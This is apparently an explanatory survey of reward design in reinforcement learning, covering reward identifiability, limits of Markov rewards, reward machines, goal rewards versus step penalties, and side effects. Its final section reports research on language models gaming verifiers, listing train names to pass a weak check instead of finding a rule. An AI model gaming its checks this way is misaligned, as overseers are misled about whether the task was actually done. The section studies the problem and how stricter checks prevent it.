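Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied learning a state-action reward from experts who may have to obey safety limits, such as a cap on the time spent in dangerous states. They showed that the learned reward must equal the true reward up to a constant if it is to give the right behaviour under all dynamics close to the original ones and for every setting of the limits. If any state-action reward is allowed and there is more than one state, demonstrations in a single environment can never determine the reward that precisely, because they don't rule out shaping.

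The designer can also restrict the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features, such as the distance to an obstacle or the energy used. If no combination of the features can reproduce a shaping term or a safety cost, the demonstrations determine the reward exactly. A designer who knows the dynamics can check this condition by comparing the ranks of a few matrices. There are therefore two ways to learn a transferable reward from one environment, and they require knowing in advance either that the reward depends only on the state or that it is built from certain features.

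The alternative is to watch the expert in several environments. Suppose a program could learn the average reward of the two-outcome action at both sets of probabilities:

0.8x + 0.2y = 7

0.5x + 0.5y = 2.5

These equations have only one solution, x = 10 and y = -5. With k possible outcomes, the program would need k sufficiently different sets of probabilities. For state-action rewards, where shaping is the only ambiguity, two sets can be enough. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a condition under which a reward learned from two experts, who share the reward but face sufficiently different dynamics, transfers to any dynamics. They give another under which one expert is enough for small changes in the dynamics. This is compatible with their earlier negative result because they now measure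 how much return the agent loses, rather than whether it behaves exactly like the expert.

Demonstrations take effort to collect, so it helps to choose the environments well. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change the weight or friction of an object, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use a program to choose the dynamics for each demonstration. It first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the dynamics where a demonstration would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, however many dynamics are available. This guarantee assumes a state-action reward made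 up of known features, so it doesn't cover transition rewards in general. In their experiments, the program needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally good reward.

A reward learned with one discount factor can also lead to the wrong behaviour with another. Skalse and Abate's example has a start, a finish and an optional stop on the way. Suppose the learned reward is 90 too high for going from the start to the stop, and 100 too low for going from the stop to the finish. With γ = 0.9, these errors change the return of the detour by 90 - 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the expert's behaviour is no evidence for or against them. With γ = 0.8, they change it by 90 - 0.8 × 100 = 10, which may be enough to make the detour attractive. Larger errors in the same proportion have larger effects, so even a tiny difference between the two discount factors can matter.

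### What the best actions reveal about the dynamics

In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) studies the reverse problem. An observer knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, and tries to infer those probabilities from which actions are best for every possible reward of a given form. Transition rewards are the most informative and state rewards the least.

A transition reward can work like a bet. Suppose the agent gains 1 point if the two-outcome action leads to A and loses x points if it leads to B. It can decline the bet by taking another action that earns nothing, and the episode ends after one step. The agent accepts when x is below 4 if A has probability 0.8, but only when x is below 1 if A has probability 0.5, so the value of x at which it starts declining reveals the odds of A.

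Batra's general proof uses the same algebra as Theorem 4.2. If two models assign different probabilities to the outcomes of an action, some reward for those outcomes averages 0 in one model and 1 in the other, and the best actions will differ. The best actions under different rewards therefore determine the probabilities in every state where the agent has at least two actions. In a state with only one action, the agent has no alternative to choose, so the probabilities can remain undetermined, but only if a bonus for visiting that state would never change the best action anywhere.

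With the other two forms of reward no such bet is possible, because the payment can't depend on the outcome. Consider three models with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, a and b. The table gives the probability that the next state is 1:

| Model | a in state 0 | b in state 0 | a in state 1 | b in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.135 | 0.455 | 0.465 | 0.625 |
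| Third | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The first and third models are Batra's, and the second follows from Batra's formula with γ = 0.8. An observer can't tell the three apart using state rewards, because in all of them b is more likely than a to lead to state 1. So b is best whenever state 1 has the higher reward, and a is best whenever state 0 does. The observer learns which action is more likely to lead to state 1, but not how much more likely.

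State-action rewards let the observer put a penalty on b and find how large it must be before the agent stops choosing b. In the first model, b raises the chance of reaching state 1 by 0.4 in state 0 and by 0.2 in state 1, so with the same policy afterwards the agent will accept twice as large a penalty in state 0 as in state 1. In the third model the increases are 0.1 and 0.3, so it will accept only a third as large a penalty in state 0. That rules out the third model but not the second, where the increases are 0.32 and 0.16. These are 0.8 times as large as in the first model, but the agent also tends to stay longer in the same state, which makes the difference in value between the two states 1.25 times as large. The two effects cancel, so the best actions are the same in both models for every state-action reward.

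Such pairs are common. With ten states and four actions in each, a model has 360 free transition probabilities. If all transitions are possible, knowing the best actions for every state-action reward still leaves a 90-dimensional family of models that fit equally well. In general, when each state has m actions, this family has 1/m as many dimensions as the full set of models.

An agent can use a model of the world to choose the right action for every state reward, or even every state-action reward, even if the model predicts the wrong outcomes. The same model may then lead it to choose badly when the reward depends on what happens next. Batra's results assume that the observer sees the best actions for every reward of the given form, which no real data set provides. How much the observer could learn from the best actions for only some rewards is still an open question.

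## Which tasks can no reward of this kind express?

None of the three forms of reward can depend on anything that happened before the current step. Researchers call such a reward a Markov reward.

This rules out some very simple tasks. Suppose the agent now starts in square 2 of the corridor with squares 0 to 5, and must visit square 0 before it goes to the goal in square 5. The goal reward can't express this task, because the last step, from square 4 to square 5, is the same whether or not the agent has visited square 0.

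A bonus for reaching the wall doesn't help, because a bonus large enough to bring the agent to the wall also keeps it from leaving for the goal. Suppose the designer adds a bonus b for every step from square 1 into square 0, with γ = 0.9. Going straight to the goal has a return of 0.9² = 0.81. Going by way of the wall takes seven steps and has a return of 0.9b + 0.9⁶, or 0.9b + 0.531, which is higher only if b is more than about 0.31. But an agent at the wall can also step away and back forever, for a return of 0.9b/(1 - 0.81). With b = 0.31 that comes to 1.47, while leaving for the goal has a return of only 0.656.

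No other Markov reward works either, because under any such reward at least one best policy fails at the task. The Bellman equation gives a best action for each state, so at least one best policy chooses its action from the current square alone. That policy takes the same action every time the agent is in square 2. If it goes right, the agent misses the wall, and if it goes left, the agent never gets past square 2 again.

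Adding one bit to the state to record whether the agent has touched the wall fixes this. The six squares become 12 states, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for arriving at square 5 with the bit set. The best policy is then to go left until the bit is set and right afterwards. All three forms of reward need the extra states here, whereas only the state reward needed them in the grid with the wall penalty.

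### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, turn this repair into a general method. A reward machine divides a task into stages, represented by a finite set of machine states. Each machine state has its own reward function, and a rule determines how the machine moves between states when certain events happen. A separate labelling function determines which events each step (s, a, s') has triggered. The corridor needs two machine states, "not touched yet" and "touched", and only the second rewards reaching the goal.

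In their main example, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot picks up coffee. Reaching the office in u₁ earns 1 and ends the episode, while reaching it in u₀ earns nothing and leaves the machine in u₀. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode without a reward. The reward for entering the office depends on the robot's history, but it is Markov if the state is the pair (s, u), where s is the robot's situation and u is the machine state. Q-learning can treat these pairs as ordinary states, although it has to learn about more of them than if the state were s alone.

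An agent that knows the machine can partly offset this drawback. After each step, it can work out what the same step would have led to in every other machine state, and learn from those imagined steps too. A robot that happens to reach the office before it has coffee also learns how to get there with coffee.

A reward machine can express any distinction between histories that a finite set of regular expressions can describe. This includes tasks with sequences, loops, conditions and prohibitions. It can't count without limit, because it has only finitely many states. For example, it can't express "visit A and B equally often" if the episode can be arbitrarily long.

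### Sets and rankings of policies

The wall task requires an agent with a memory. Depending on what counts as a task, there are also tasks that no Markov reward can express even though the policies that carry them out need no memory. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a task is a single deterministic policy, a suitable reward always exists. For example, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy would choose, and 0 otherwise. They consider this definition too weak because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward should also rank the other policies correctly.

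In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, David Abel and colleagues consider three richer kinds of task:

- A set of acceptable policies, which should all have the same value from the starting state, higher than that of any other policy. In a looser version their values may differ, as long as each beats every unacceptable policy.
- A ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- A ranking of trajectories, meaning runs of a fixed length. A designer might prefer runs that safely reach the goal within 30 steps, and after those, runs that reach some halfway point within 20.

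For each kind, they prove that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. Their main example has two states, X and Y, and two actions, 1 and 2. A policy is acceptable exactly when it takes different actions in the two states. The policy π₁₂ takes action 1 in X and action 2 in Y, and the others are named the same way, so π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable, while π₁₁ and π₂₂ are not.

Suppose the agent starts in X and both actions always lead to the other state. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions in X, and y₁ and y₂ those in Y. The agent is in X on every second step, and the discounts for those steps add up to p = 1/(1 - γ²). The discounts for the steps in Y add up to q = γ/(1 - γ²). The four policies then have these values:

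V(π₁₂) = px₁ + qy₂

V(π₂₁) = px₂ + qy₁

V(π₁₁) = px₁ + qy₁

V(π₂₂) = px₂ + qy₂

The values of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as the values of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, their sum would have to be larger, so no reward can express the task, even in the looser sense. A transition reward doesn't help, because the next state is always the same. According to Abel and colleagues, choosing a different discount factor or different dynamics would not help either.

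A more natural task of this type is "always move in the same direction" in a grid world. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. Whether going up is right in one square depends on what the policy does in the other squares, and a reward for a single step can't depend on that.

### Finding a reward, or showing that there is none

A computer can settle whether a given task has a suitable reward, provided it knows the dynamics. The value of a policy is

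V = Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a)

where ρ(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The dynamics determine ρ for each policy, so the only unknowns are the rewards, and "this policy is better than that one" is a linear inequality in them. Linear programming is a standard way to solve such systems.

Given a set of acceptable policies, the program requires all of them to have equal values and each of their neighbours outside the set to be worse by at least some margin ε. A neighbour is a policy that differs in only one state. If the program finds rewards with a positive ε, it returns them; otherwise, no suitable reward exists. Comparing only neighbours greatly reduces the work. For example, with four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies, but each has only eight neighbours.

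Checking the neighbours is enough because an agent can get from any policy to a best one by changing its action in one state at a time, improving with each change. A path that starts at an unacceptable policy must pass through a neighbour before it enters the acceptable set, so the starting policy is no better than that neighbour. In the two-state example, the neighbours are π₁₁ and π₂₂. Adding up the requirements gives ε ≤ 0, so the program correctly reports failure.

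The method requires that rewards can be any number. If every reward has to be 0 or 1, deciding whether some reward function produces a given list of comparisons between policies is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in all cases.

Abel and colleagues used the program to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward was lower for larger sets and for sets whose policies differed more from one another, and higher under the looser definition. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not confined to rare cases. But the sets were random, whereas a designer has a purpose in mind, so these shares don't measure how often a designer will want an inexpressible task.

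They also used the program to produce a reward for Russell and Norvig's small grid, with slippery floors and two acceptable policies. Both policies are very cautious: next to the square with a reward of -1, they never risk slipping into it. Q-learning soon found one of them using the new reward. With the usual rewards of 1 and -1, it settled on slightly different behaviour, because those rewards define a slightly different task.

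### Which preferences can become a reward

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) start from a designer's preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, instead of preferences between policies. The designer then prefers one policy to another if, from some history length onwards, it always leads to the better gamble. They ask when a Markov reward can reproduce such preferences.

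Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two gambles, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
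- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Together these guarantee that a single number u(h), the utility of the history h, captures the preferences through its expected value. That already gives a reward of sorts, namely the change in utility with each step, but this reward can depend on the whole history. A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step t in front of two histories A and B. The difference in utility between them must then shrink by a factor γ(t), which depends only on t:

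u(t, A) - u(t, B) = γ(t) [u(A) - u(B)]

Now let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and call the utility of the single step r(t). The equation becomes

u(t, A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

which is the reward for one step plus the discounted return from the rest. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions exactly when there is a Markov reward that represents them, with a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step.

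The two-state task breaks the fifth condition. Under that condition, adding a first step can shrink or remove a preference but cannot reverse it. After action 1 in X, the designer prefers action 2 in Y, which requires action 2 to be better in itself. But after action 2 in X, the designer prefers action 1 in Y, which requires the opposite.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives another counterexample, in which the only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the starting state and action 1 in a second state that it never reaches. No reward can make this policy better than one that takes action 2 in both states, because the two policies lead to identical histories. Bowling and colleagues reply that a preference between them is not a preference about outcomes. This seems right, unless the designer expects the agent to end up in the second state one day. In that case the model should include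 some chance of starting there.

The theorem shows only that the reward hypothesis holds for Markov rewards when a goal meets the five conditions, not that every sensible goal meets them. Anyone who thinks some goals involve values too different to compare, such as justice and mercy, will reject completeness, and the theorem gives them no reason to accept it.

### Several rewards instead of one

Another way to express more tasks is to give the agent several rewards and keep them separate. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves the two-state task with two. The first reward is 1 for each use of action 2 and the second is -1, and action 1 earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, a policy is acceptable if its first return is at least 2 and its second at least -8. In other words, the discounted number of times it uses action 2 must lie between 2 and 8:

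| Policy | Discounted uses of action 2 | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|
| π₁₁ | 0 | No |
| π₁₂ | 4.74 | Yes |
| π₂₁ | 5.26 | Yes |
| π₂₂ | 10 | No |

More generally, a set of rewards, each with a lower limit, can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, unless an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one have the same expected number of visits to every state and action. This never requires more rewards than there are unacceptable policies.

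The result is weaker for policies that act at random. An agent that tosses a coin in each state uses action 2 for a discounted total of 5, so it passes both tests, even though half the time it takes the same action in Y as it just took in X. Adding more rewards can't exclude this agent, because its expected visits are the average of those of π₁₂ and π₂₁, so it meets every limit that both of them meet.

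A designer can also use several rewards to express strict priorities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers a designer for whom even the smallest increase in the chance of a disaster outweighs any ordinary gain. This preference violates continuity, because no gamble that includes the disaster is as good as a mediocre but safe outcome. The paper represents the preference with two numbers that the agent compares in order, first safety and then ordinary reward. In the paper's example, the agent gives up a high reward for a safer route, but takes the higher reward when both routes are equally safe.

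A single reward with a large penalty only approximates a strict priority. If a disaster carries a penalty of 1,000 points, the agent will accept a risk below one in a thousand to gain 1 point. In any one finite environment, a large enough penalty makes the right policy best, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies. But it won't rank all policies correctly, and it may be too small for an environment with lower risks. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward on the same states can reproduce a ranking built from several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. This excludes strict priorities and rules such as "judge each policy by its worst score", except in trivial cases.

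### A narrow form or a badly chosen state

The impossibility proofs for single rewards all assume that the states are fixed. Under that assumption, Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. This limit matters in practice when nobody can change the states, for example because the agent has no memory or because a researcher is learning the reward from data that leave out the relevant past.

If the designer can change the states, the wall task and the two-state task look more like mistakes in the model. A state has to account for future rewards, so the square alone was not an adequate state for an agent that has to touch the wall first. Likewise, the two-state task becomes expressible if state Y records which action the agent has just taken in X, because the designer can then give a reward of 1 for taking the other action. Bowling and colleagues credit a repair of this kind to *Expressing Non-Markov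 Reward to a Markov Agent*, by Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022). The agent also has to observe the extra information. If only the designer tracks it, an agent in square 2 of the corridor can't tell whether to go left or right.

Taken to the extreme, this argument makes the reward hypothesis easy to defend, because if the state is the entire history, every reward that depends on history is Markov. But then no state occurs twice in an episode, and two actions give more than a million possible histories after 20 steps, so the agent can hardly learn from repetition. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, emphasise that much of the appeal of Markov rewards is computational, because they suit the standard methods for planning and learning. A reward machine keeps that advantage by storing only the information about the history that the task requires.

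Extra memory doesn't make strict priorities continuous, and it doesn't help with tasks about what the agent could do, as opposed to what it does. Skalse and Abate's example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. Two agents in different environments can have identical histories even though only one can still return. For any one environment, a designer can work out which states have no way back and penalize them, but no single reward does this for every environment. Skalse and Abate argue that instructions like this would be especially useful for agents trained in simulators, where an agent told only to avoid unsafe states may stay too close to them if the risk is lower in the simulator than in reality.

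## When does paying only for arrival at the goal state the right task?

Many tasks need no memory. The agent has to reach a goal, and the designer rewards it for arriving. The best policy may still differ from what the designer intended, because "reach the goal" doesn't specify how quickly or reliably the agent should get there, or what side effects are acceptable. The answers depend on whether the designer uses a goal reward or a step penalty, and on the discount factor.

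### Chance of arrival and time of arrival

Let T be the number of steps the agent takes to reach the goal, with T infinite if it never gets there. Assume for now that only arrival ends the episode. The two sparse rewards then give three different objectives:

- With the goal reward and γ below 1, the return is γ^(T-1), or 0 if the agent never arrives, so the best policy maximises E[γ^(T-1)].
- With the step penalty and no discounting, the return is -T, so the best policy minimises E[T].
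- With the goal reward and no discounting, the return is 1 if the agent ever arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The best policy maximises the probability of arrival, and time plays no part.

Planning researchers call the second objective the stochastic shortest path problem. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) expresses the third as a cost of -1 for entering the terminal state and 0 for every other step, which is the goal reward with its sign reversed.

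If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, T is a fixed number. The first two objectives then agree, because γ^(T-1) falls as T rises. Koprulu, Li and colleagues (2024) make this assumption in *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* so that a higher value means fewer steps to the goal.

With chance involved, the objectives can disagree. Suppose route A takes either 2 steps or 20, with equal probability, and route B always takes 10:

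| Objective | Route A | Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[γ^(T-1)] with γ = 0.9 | 0.518 | 0.387 | A |
| E[T] | 11 | 10 | B |
| Probability of arriving | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| Probability of arriving within 15 steps | 0.5 | 1 | B |

Under the discounted goal reward, the quick outcome of route A is worth 0.9 and the slow one 0.9¹⁹, or 0.135. The slow outcome is already worth so little that making it slower lowers route A's value only slightly. If it took 200 steps instead of 20, route A's expected time would be 101 steps, but the route would still be worth 0.45, more than route B.

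An agent with this objective prefers an uncertain arrival time to a certain one with the same average. *Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal* (2026) relates this preference to the curvature of the discount function. If the function is convex, meaning that it falls steeply at first and then flattens out, the decision maker is risk-seeking about arrival times. The function γ^(T-1) is convex. With γ = 0.9, route A is as good as arriving for certain after about 7.3 steps, even though its average arrival time is 11 steps.

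A designer with a deadline usually wants the opposite. The last row of the table is an example of what *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) calls the percentile problem, in which the agent maximises the probability of taking a short path. The paper recommends this objective for risk-averse people.

The gamble is right in some settings. Van Roy's interpretation of γ as a constant chance of survival also applies here. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) shows that maximising a discounted reward for reaching a target is the same as maximising the probability of reaching it before a random stopping time. If a robot really has a one-in-ten chance of breaking down after each step, it should take route A, which gets it to the goal in working order 52% of the time, compared with 39% for route B. But *Examining average and discounted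 reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a constant γ may misrepresent a risk that depends on where the agent is or what it does. A designer who chose γ only to keep sums finite also did not intend it as a breakdown rate.

The taste for gambling comes from the discount, not from paying 1 at the end instead of charging 1 per step. The discounted return under the step penalty can be rewritten as

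-(1 - γ^T)/(1 - γ) = -1/(1 - γ) + [γ/(1 - γ)] γ^(T-1)

For γ = 0.9, the return under the step penalty is -10 + 9γ^(T-1). This is the return under the goal reward multiplied by 9 and lowered by 10, so all policies rank in the same order under both rewards. Route A scores -5.34 and route B -6.51. Switching from the goal reward to the step penalty while leaving γ at 0.9 therefore doesn't change the task.

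Raising γ does change which route is better. The two routes are equally good at a γ of about 0.975, and at γ = 0.99 route B is ahead, 0.914 to 0.908. When γ is close to 1, γ^(T-1) is roughly 1 - (1 - γ)(T - 1), so among policies that are sure to arrive, the discounted goal reward favours the one with the lowest expected time to the goal.

If the designer cares only about the probability of success, γ has to be high enough that discounting doesn't distort it much. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that when an episode lasts at most H steps and ends early on success or failure, a γ of at least (1 - ξ)^(1/H) keeps the error due to discounting below ξ for every policy. With a limit of 20 steps and an error of 0.01, this rule requires a γ of at least 0.9995.

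Setting γ to exactly 1 removes the error but creates a different problem. In the corridor, an agent that wanders at random eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, so it earns the same expected return as one that walks straight there. Every action in every square also has a Q-value of 1, because an agent that goes left can still turn round later and reach the goal. An agent that picks any action with the highest Q-value may therefore go left for ever. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, note that the Bellman equation for this objective can have several solutions, so their algorithm includes an extra procedure for finding and removing such traps.

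### When the agent may never arrive

The step penalty fails if every policy has some chance of getting stuck forever. The expected number of steps is then infinite for all of them, so the reward can't be used to tell a good policy from a bad one.

Kolobov and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is to give failure a finite penalty. In their example, someone remembers only on the day that they have a ticket for a concert in another city. A business jet would almost certainly get them there in time. A regular airline is much cheaper, but they might miss their connection. Missing the concert costs no more than the price of the ticket, so the airline is the sensible choice. The second remedy is to maximise the probability of success first, and then minimise the cost only among the policies that achieve this maximum. It suits tasks where no finite penalty seems right, such as an expedition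 to the top of Mount Everest, where failure can mean death.

A route C that reaches the goal in 5 steps with probability 0.9, and otherwise leaves the agent stuck, shows how these remedies can differ from the goal reward. Under the goal reward with γ = 0.9, route C has a value of 0.9 × 0.9⁴ = 0.59, so it ranks above the safe route B, which has a value of 0.387. If routes are ranked first by probability of success, B ranks higher. If getting stuck counts as D steps in total, C takes 4.5 + 0.1D steps on average, which is fewer than B's 10 as long as D is below 55. Discounting the goal reward therefore implicitly determines how much the risk of failure lowers a route's value, and a designer who hasn't done this calculation probably doesn't know by how much.

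A finite penalty for failure can make a state from which the goal is still reachable worse than a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues describe a state whose only action has a tiny chance of leading to the goal but carries a penalty slightly larger than that chance is worth. They solve this by letting the agent give up and take the failure penalty whenever the expected penalty for continuing is at least as large. They also show that once the failure penalty is large enough, the best policy is the same as when reaching the goal takes priority over keeping other penalties low.

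A designer who puts success first must still decide how to count the costs of failed runs. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes two versions. The first counts only the costs of successful runs, so the agent can incur any cost in a run that ends up failing. The second also counts the costs of a failed run up to the point where the goal became unreachable.

### When failure ends the episode

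So far, an agent that failed stayed stuck forever. In many tasks, failure instead ends the episode, as when a robot falls over or a car crashes. With a step penalty, failing early can then give the agent its highest possible return, because the penalties stop when the episode ends.

Suppose the corridor has a pit in square 0, the agent starts in square 1, and falling into the pit ends the episode. With a reward of -1 per step, walking to the goal in square 5 takes four steps and scores -4. Jumping into the pit takes one step and scores -1, so the best policy is to jump. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a constant negative reward encourages the agent to minimise the number of steps to any terminal state, whether or not it is the goal. Under the goal reward, jumping into the pit scores 0 and walking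 to the goal scores 0.9³ = 0.729, so the agent walks to the goal.

For the same reason, as Müller and Kudenko also point out, adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when episodes end. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward in the corridor with the pit, each ordinary step gives -1 and the step into the goal gives 0. Without discounting, walking to the goal then scores -3 and jumping into the pit scores -1, so the agent jumps. If the designer adds 1 instead, each extra step gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that paces between the pit and the goal forever collects 10, while one that goes straight to the goal collects 4.17 before the episode ends.

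The designer can fix the step penalty by adding an extra penalty for falling into the pit. In this corridor the extra penalty has to be more than 3, but if the goal is in square 100 it has to be more than 98, so the right value depends on the size of the problem. It is safer to keep penalizing the agent by 1 per step after it falls in. With γ = 0.9, an agent that falls in then gets a total discounted penalty of 10, which is more than it would get on any route to the goal. The step penalty then ranks policies exactly as the discounted goal reward does.

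The goal reward has a milder version of the same fault, because it treats all failures alike. Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two roads. On the first, it has a 91% chance of delivering the parcel and a 9% chance of ending up in the river. On the second, it has a 90% chance of delivering the parcel and a 10% chance of coming home with it undamaged. Without discounting, a reward of 1 for delivery gives the first road an expected reward of 0.91 and the second 0.90, so the first ranks higher, although most owners would choose the second.

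### When arrival does not end the episode

If the agent can stay at the goal or leave it, and the episode continues either way, "rewarding the goal" can mean two things.

The designer can give a reward of 1 for every step that ends at the goal, which amounts to a state reward. The best policy is to go to the goal and stay there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted return from the step on which the agent arrives is 1/(1 - 0.9) = 10. For a reward of R₊ per step, the general formula is R₊/(1 - γ). *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) uses this formula to recognise when a robot must already be at its goal.

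Or the designer can pay only for entering:

R(s, a, s') = 1 if s' is the goal and s is not, and 0 otherwise

Like the wall penalty, this depends on both squares. It sounds closer to "pay for arrival", but it has a worse result. An agent that arrives and stays receives 1. An agent that steps out and comes back receives another 1 every second step, for a total of

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 - 0.81) = 5.26

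The best policy is to keep entering and leaving the goal forever, just as an agent that earns a bonus for touching the wall can keep stepping away and touching it again.

To stop the agent from leaving and re-entering the goal to collect the reward again, the designer can end the episode on arrival, or add one bit to the state to record that the agent has received its reward. A penalty of 1 for each departure also works. With a discount factor of 0.9, going in and out repeatedly is then worth 1 - 0.9 + 0.81 - …, or about 0.53, which is less than the 1 for staying.

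Rewarding the agent for every step it spends at the goal is harmless in comparison. If the agent can be sure of staying there, this leads to the same route as rewarding arrival, because it multiplies every return by 10. The two rewards can favor different routes when staying is difficult. Suppose two places count as the goal. The near one is one step away, but the agent has a 50% risk of slipping off for good at each step it spends there. The far one is five steps away, and the agent can stay there without risk. If only arrival is rewarded, the agent goes to the near place, where the return is 1, compared with 0.66 for the far one. If every step at the goal is rewarded, it goes to the far place, where the return is 6.56, compared with 1.82 for the near one. Rewarding only arrival suits a robot that has to deliver a letter, while rewarding every step at the goal suits one that has to hold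 a door open.

### What the goal test does not price

A goal test depends on only one fact about the world. Suppose a robot has to cross a room to a door. The direct route takes five steps, and on the third the robot knocks over a vase and breaks it. A longer route takes seven steps and leaves the vase alone. Under the goal reward with γ = 0.9, the direct route has a value of 0.656 and the longer one 0.531, so the best policy breaks the vase. Because the reward doesn't depend on the vase, the robot would break it to save even one step, however much the vase was worth.

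To protect the vase, the designer must first make sure that the state records whether it is whole. The penalty can then take one of two forms. A transition penalty charges c once, on the step when the vase goes from whole to broken. A state penalty charges d on every step that ends with the vase broken. With γ = 0.9, the total charges are as follows:

| Situation | Transition penalty | State penalty |
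|---|---|---|
| Vase breaks on the third of five steps | 0.81c | 2.20d |
| Vase breaks on the last of five steps | 0.66c | 0.66d |
| Vase is already broken, robot needs five steps | 0 | 4.10d |
| Vase breaks on the first step of a task that never ends | c | 10d |

If the task never ends and nobody can mend the vase, a single penalty c for breaking it is equivalent to a penalty d = (1 - γ)c on every step it stays broken, which here is c/10. This equivalence fails when the episode ends at the door. The robot gains 0.125 in discounted return by going straight through the vase. A single penalty of 0.2 reduces its return by 0.162, so it goes round. A penalty of 0.02 per step reduces its return by only 0.044, because the episode ends two steps after the accident, so it breaks the vase. A per-step penalty is weakest when the damage happens just before the episode ends.

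A state penalty also penalizes the robot for damage it didn't do. Suppose the vase was broken before the robot started, the door is 40 steps away, and one step away is a stairwell where a fall would end the episode. With a penalty of 0.02 per step, walking to the door scores about -0.18, since the distant reward is discounted to only 0.016, while falling down the stairs scores -0.02. This is the same problem as the pit in the corridor, except that the step penalty comes from the broken vase.

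Unlike a transition penalty, a state penalty gives the robot a reason to mend the vase if it can. If the designer rewards mending instead, the robot may break vases in order to mend them. Both penalties apply regardless of who broke the vase. If a cat knocks it over, the robot still receives the transition penalty, which may give it a reason to shut the cat out. To penalize only the robot's own accidents, the designer has to include the cause in the state.

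Both penalties cover only the vase. The room may also contain a lamp, a power cable and a sleeping cat, and each needs its own entry in the state and its own penalty. The designer can't tell from the goal reward which entries are missing.

### Passing the test without doing the task

The goal test can also be wrong, either by failing an agent that has done the task or by passing one that hasn't. The second error is usually much worse. Suppose a test misses 30% of successes at random. Every policy's expected return is then 0.7 times what it was, so the best policy doesn't change. This isn't true if the test always rejects one particular way of succeeding. But if the test passes in some place that is easier to reach than the goal, the best policy is to go there. Lin and colleagues found the same asymmetry in learning when they flipped rewards at random for a simulated robot arm. The arm still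 learned to reach its target when a very high proportion of successes went unrewarded, but its performance dropped sharply as false passes became more common.

Language models often train on a goal reward of this kind, called an outcome reward. A program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of this kind of training, warns that the checking program can be wrong, and that training builds its errors into the model's behavior.

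Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used logic puzzles about trains to measure whether models solve a task or only pass its check. Each puzzle lists some trains, describes their cars and states which go east. The model has to find the rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual check only tests whether the answer sorts the listed trains correctly, so a model can pass by naming the eastbound trains one by one. Helff and colleagues therefore added a second check that renames all the trains and cars, so that a real rule still works but a list of names fails.

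On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 passed the first check but failed the second 4 times, and the smaller GPT-5 nano did so 368 times. Of the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano passed 184 with a list of this kind and found a real rule for about 3%. The models that, as far as outsiders can tell, were not trained on checkable answers never did this.

Comparing different companies' models can't establish the cause, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one small model that differed only in the check that set the reward. With the weak check, the copy's scores on the two checks rose together for about 250 training steps and then separated. After 500 steps, the gap between them was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. With the strict check, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one type of puzzle and one small model, but it is direct evidence that the reward caused the behaviour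 and that a better goal test prevented it.

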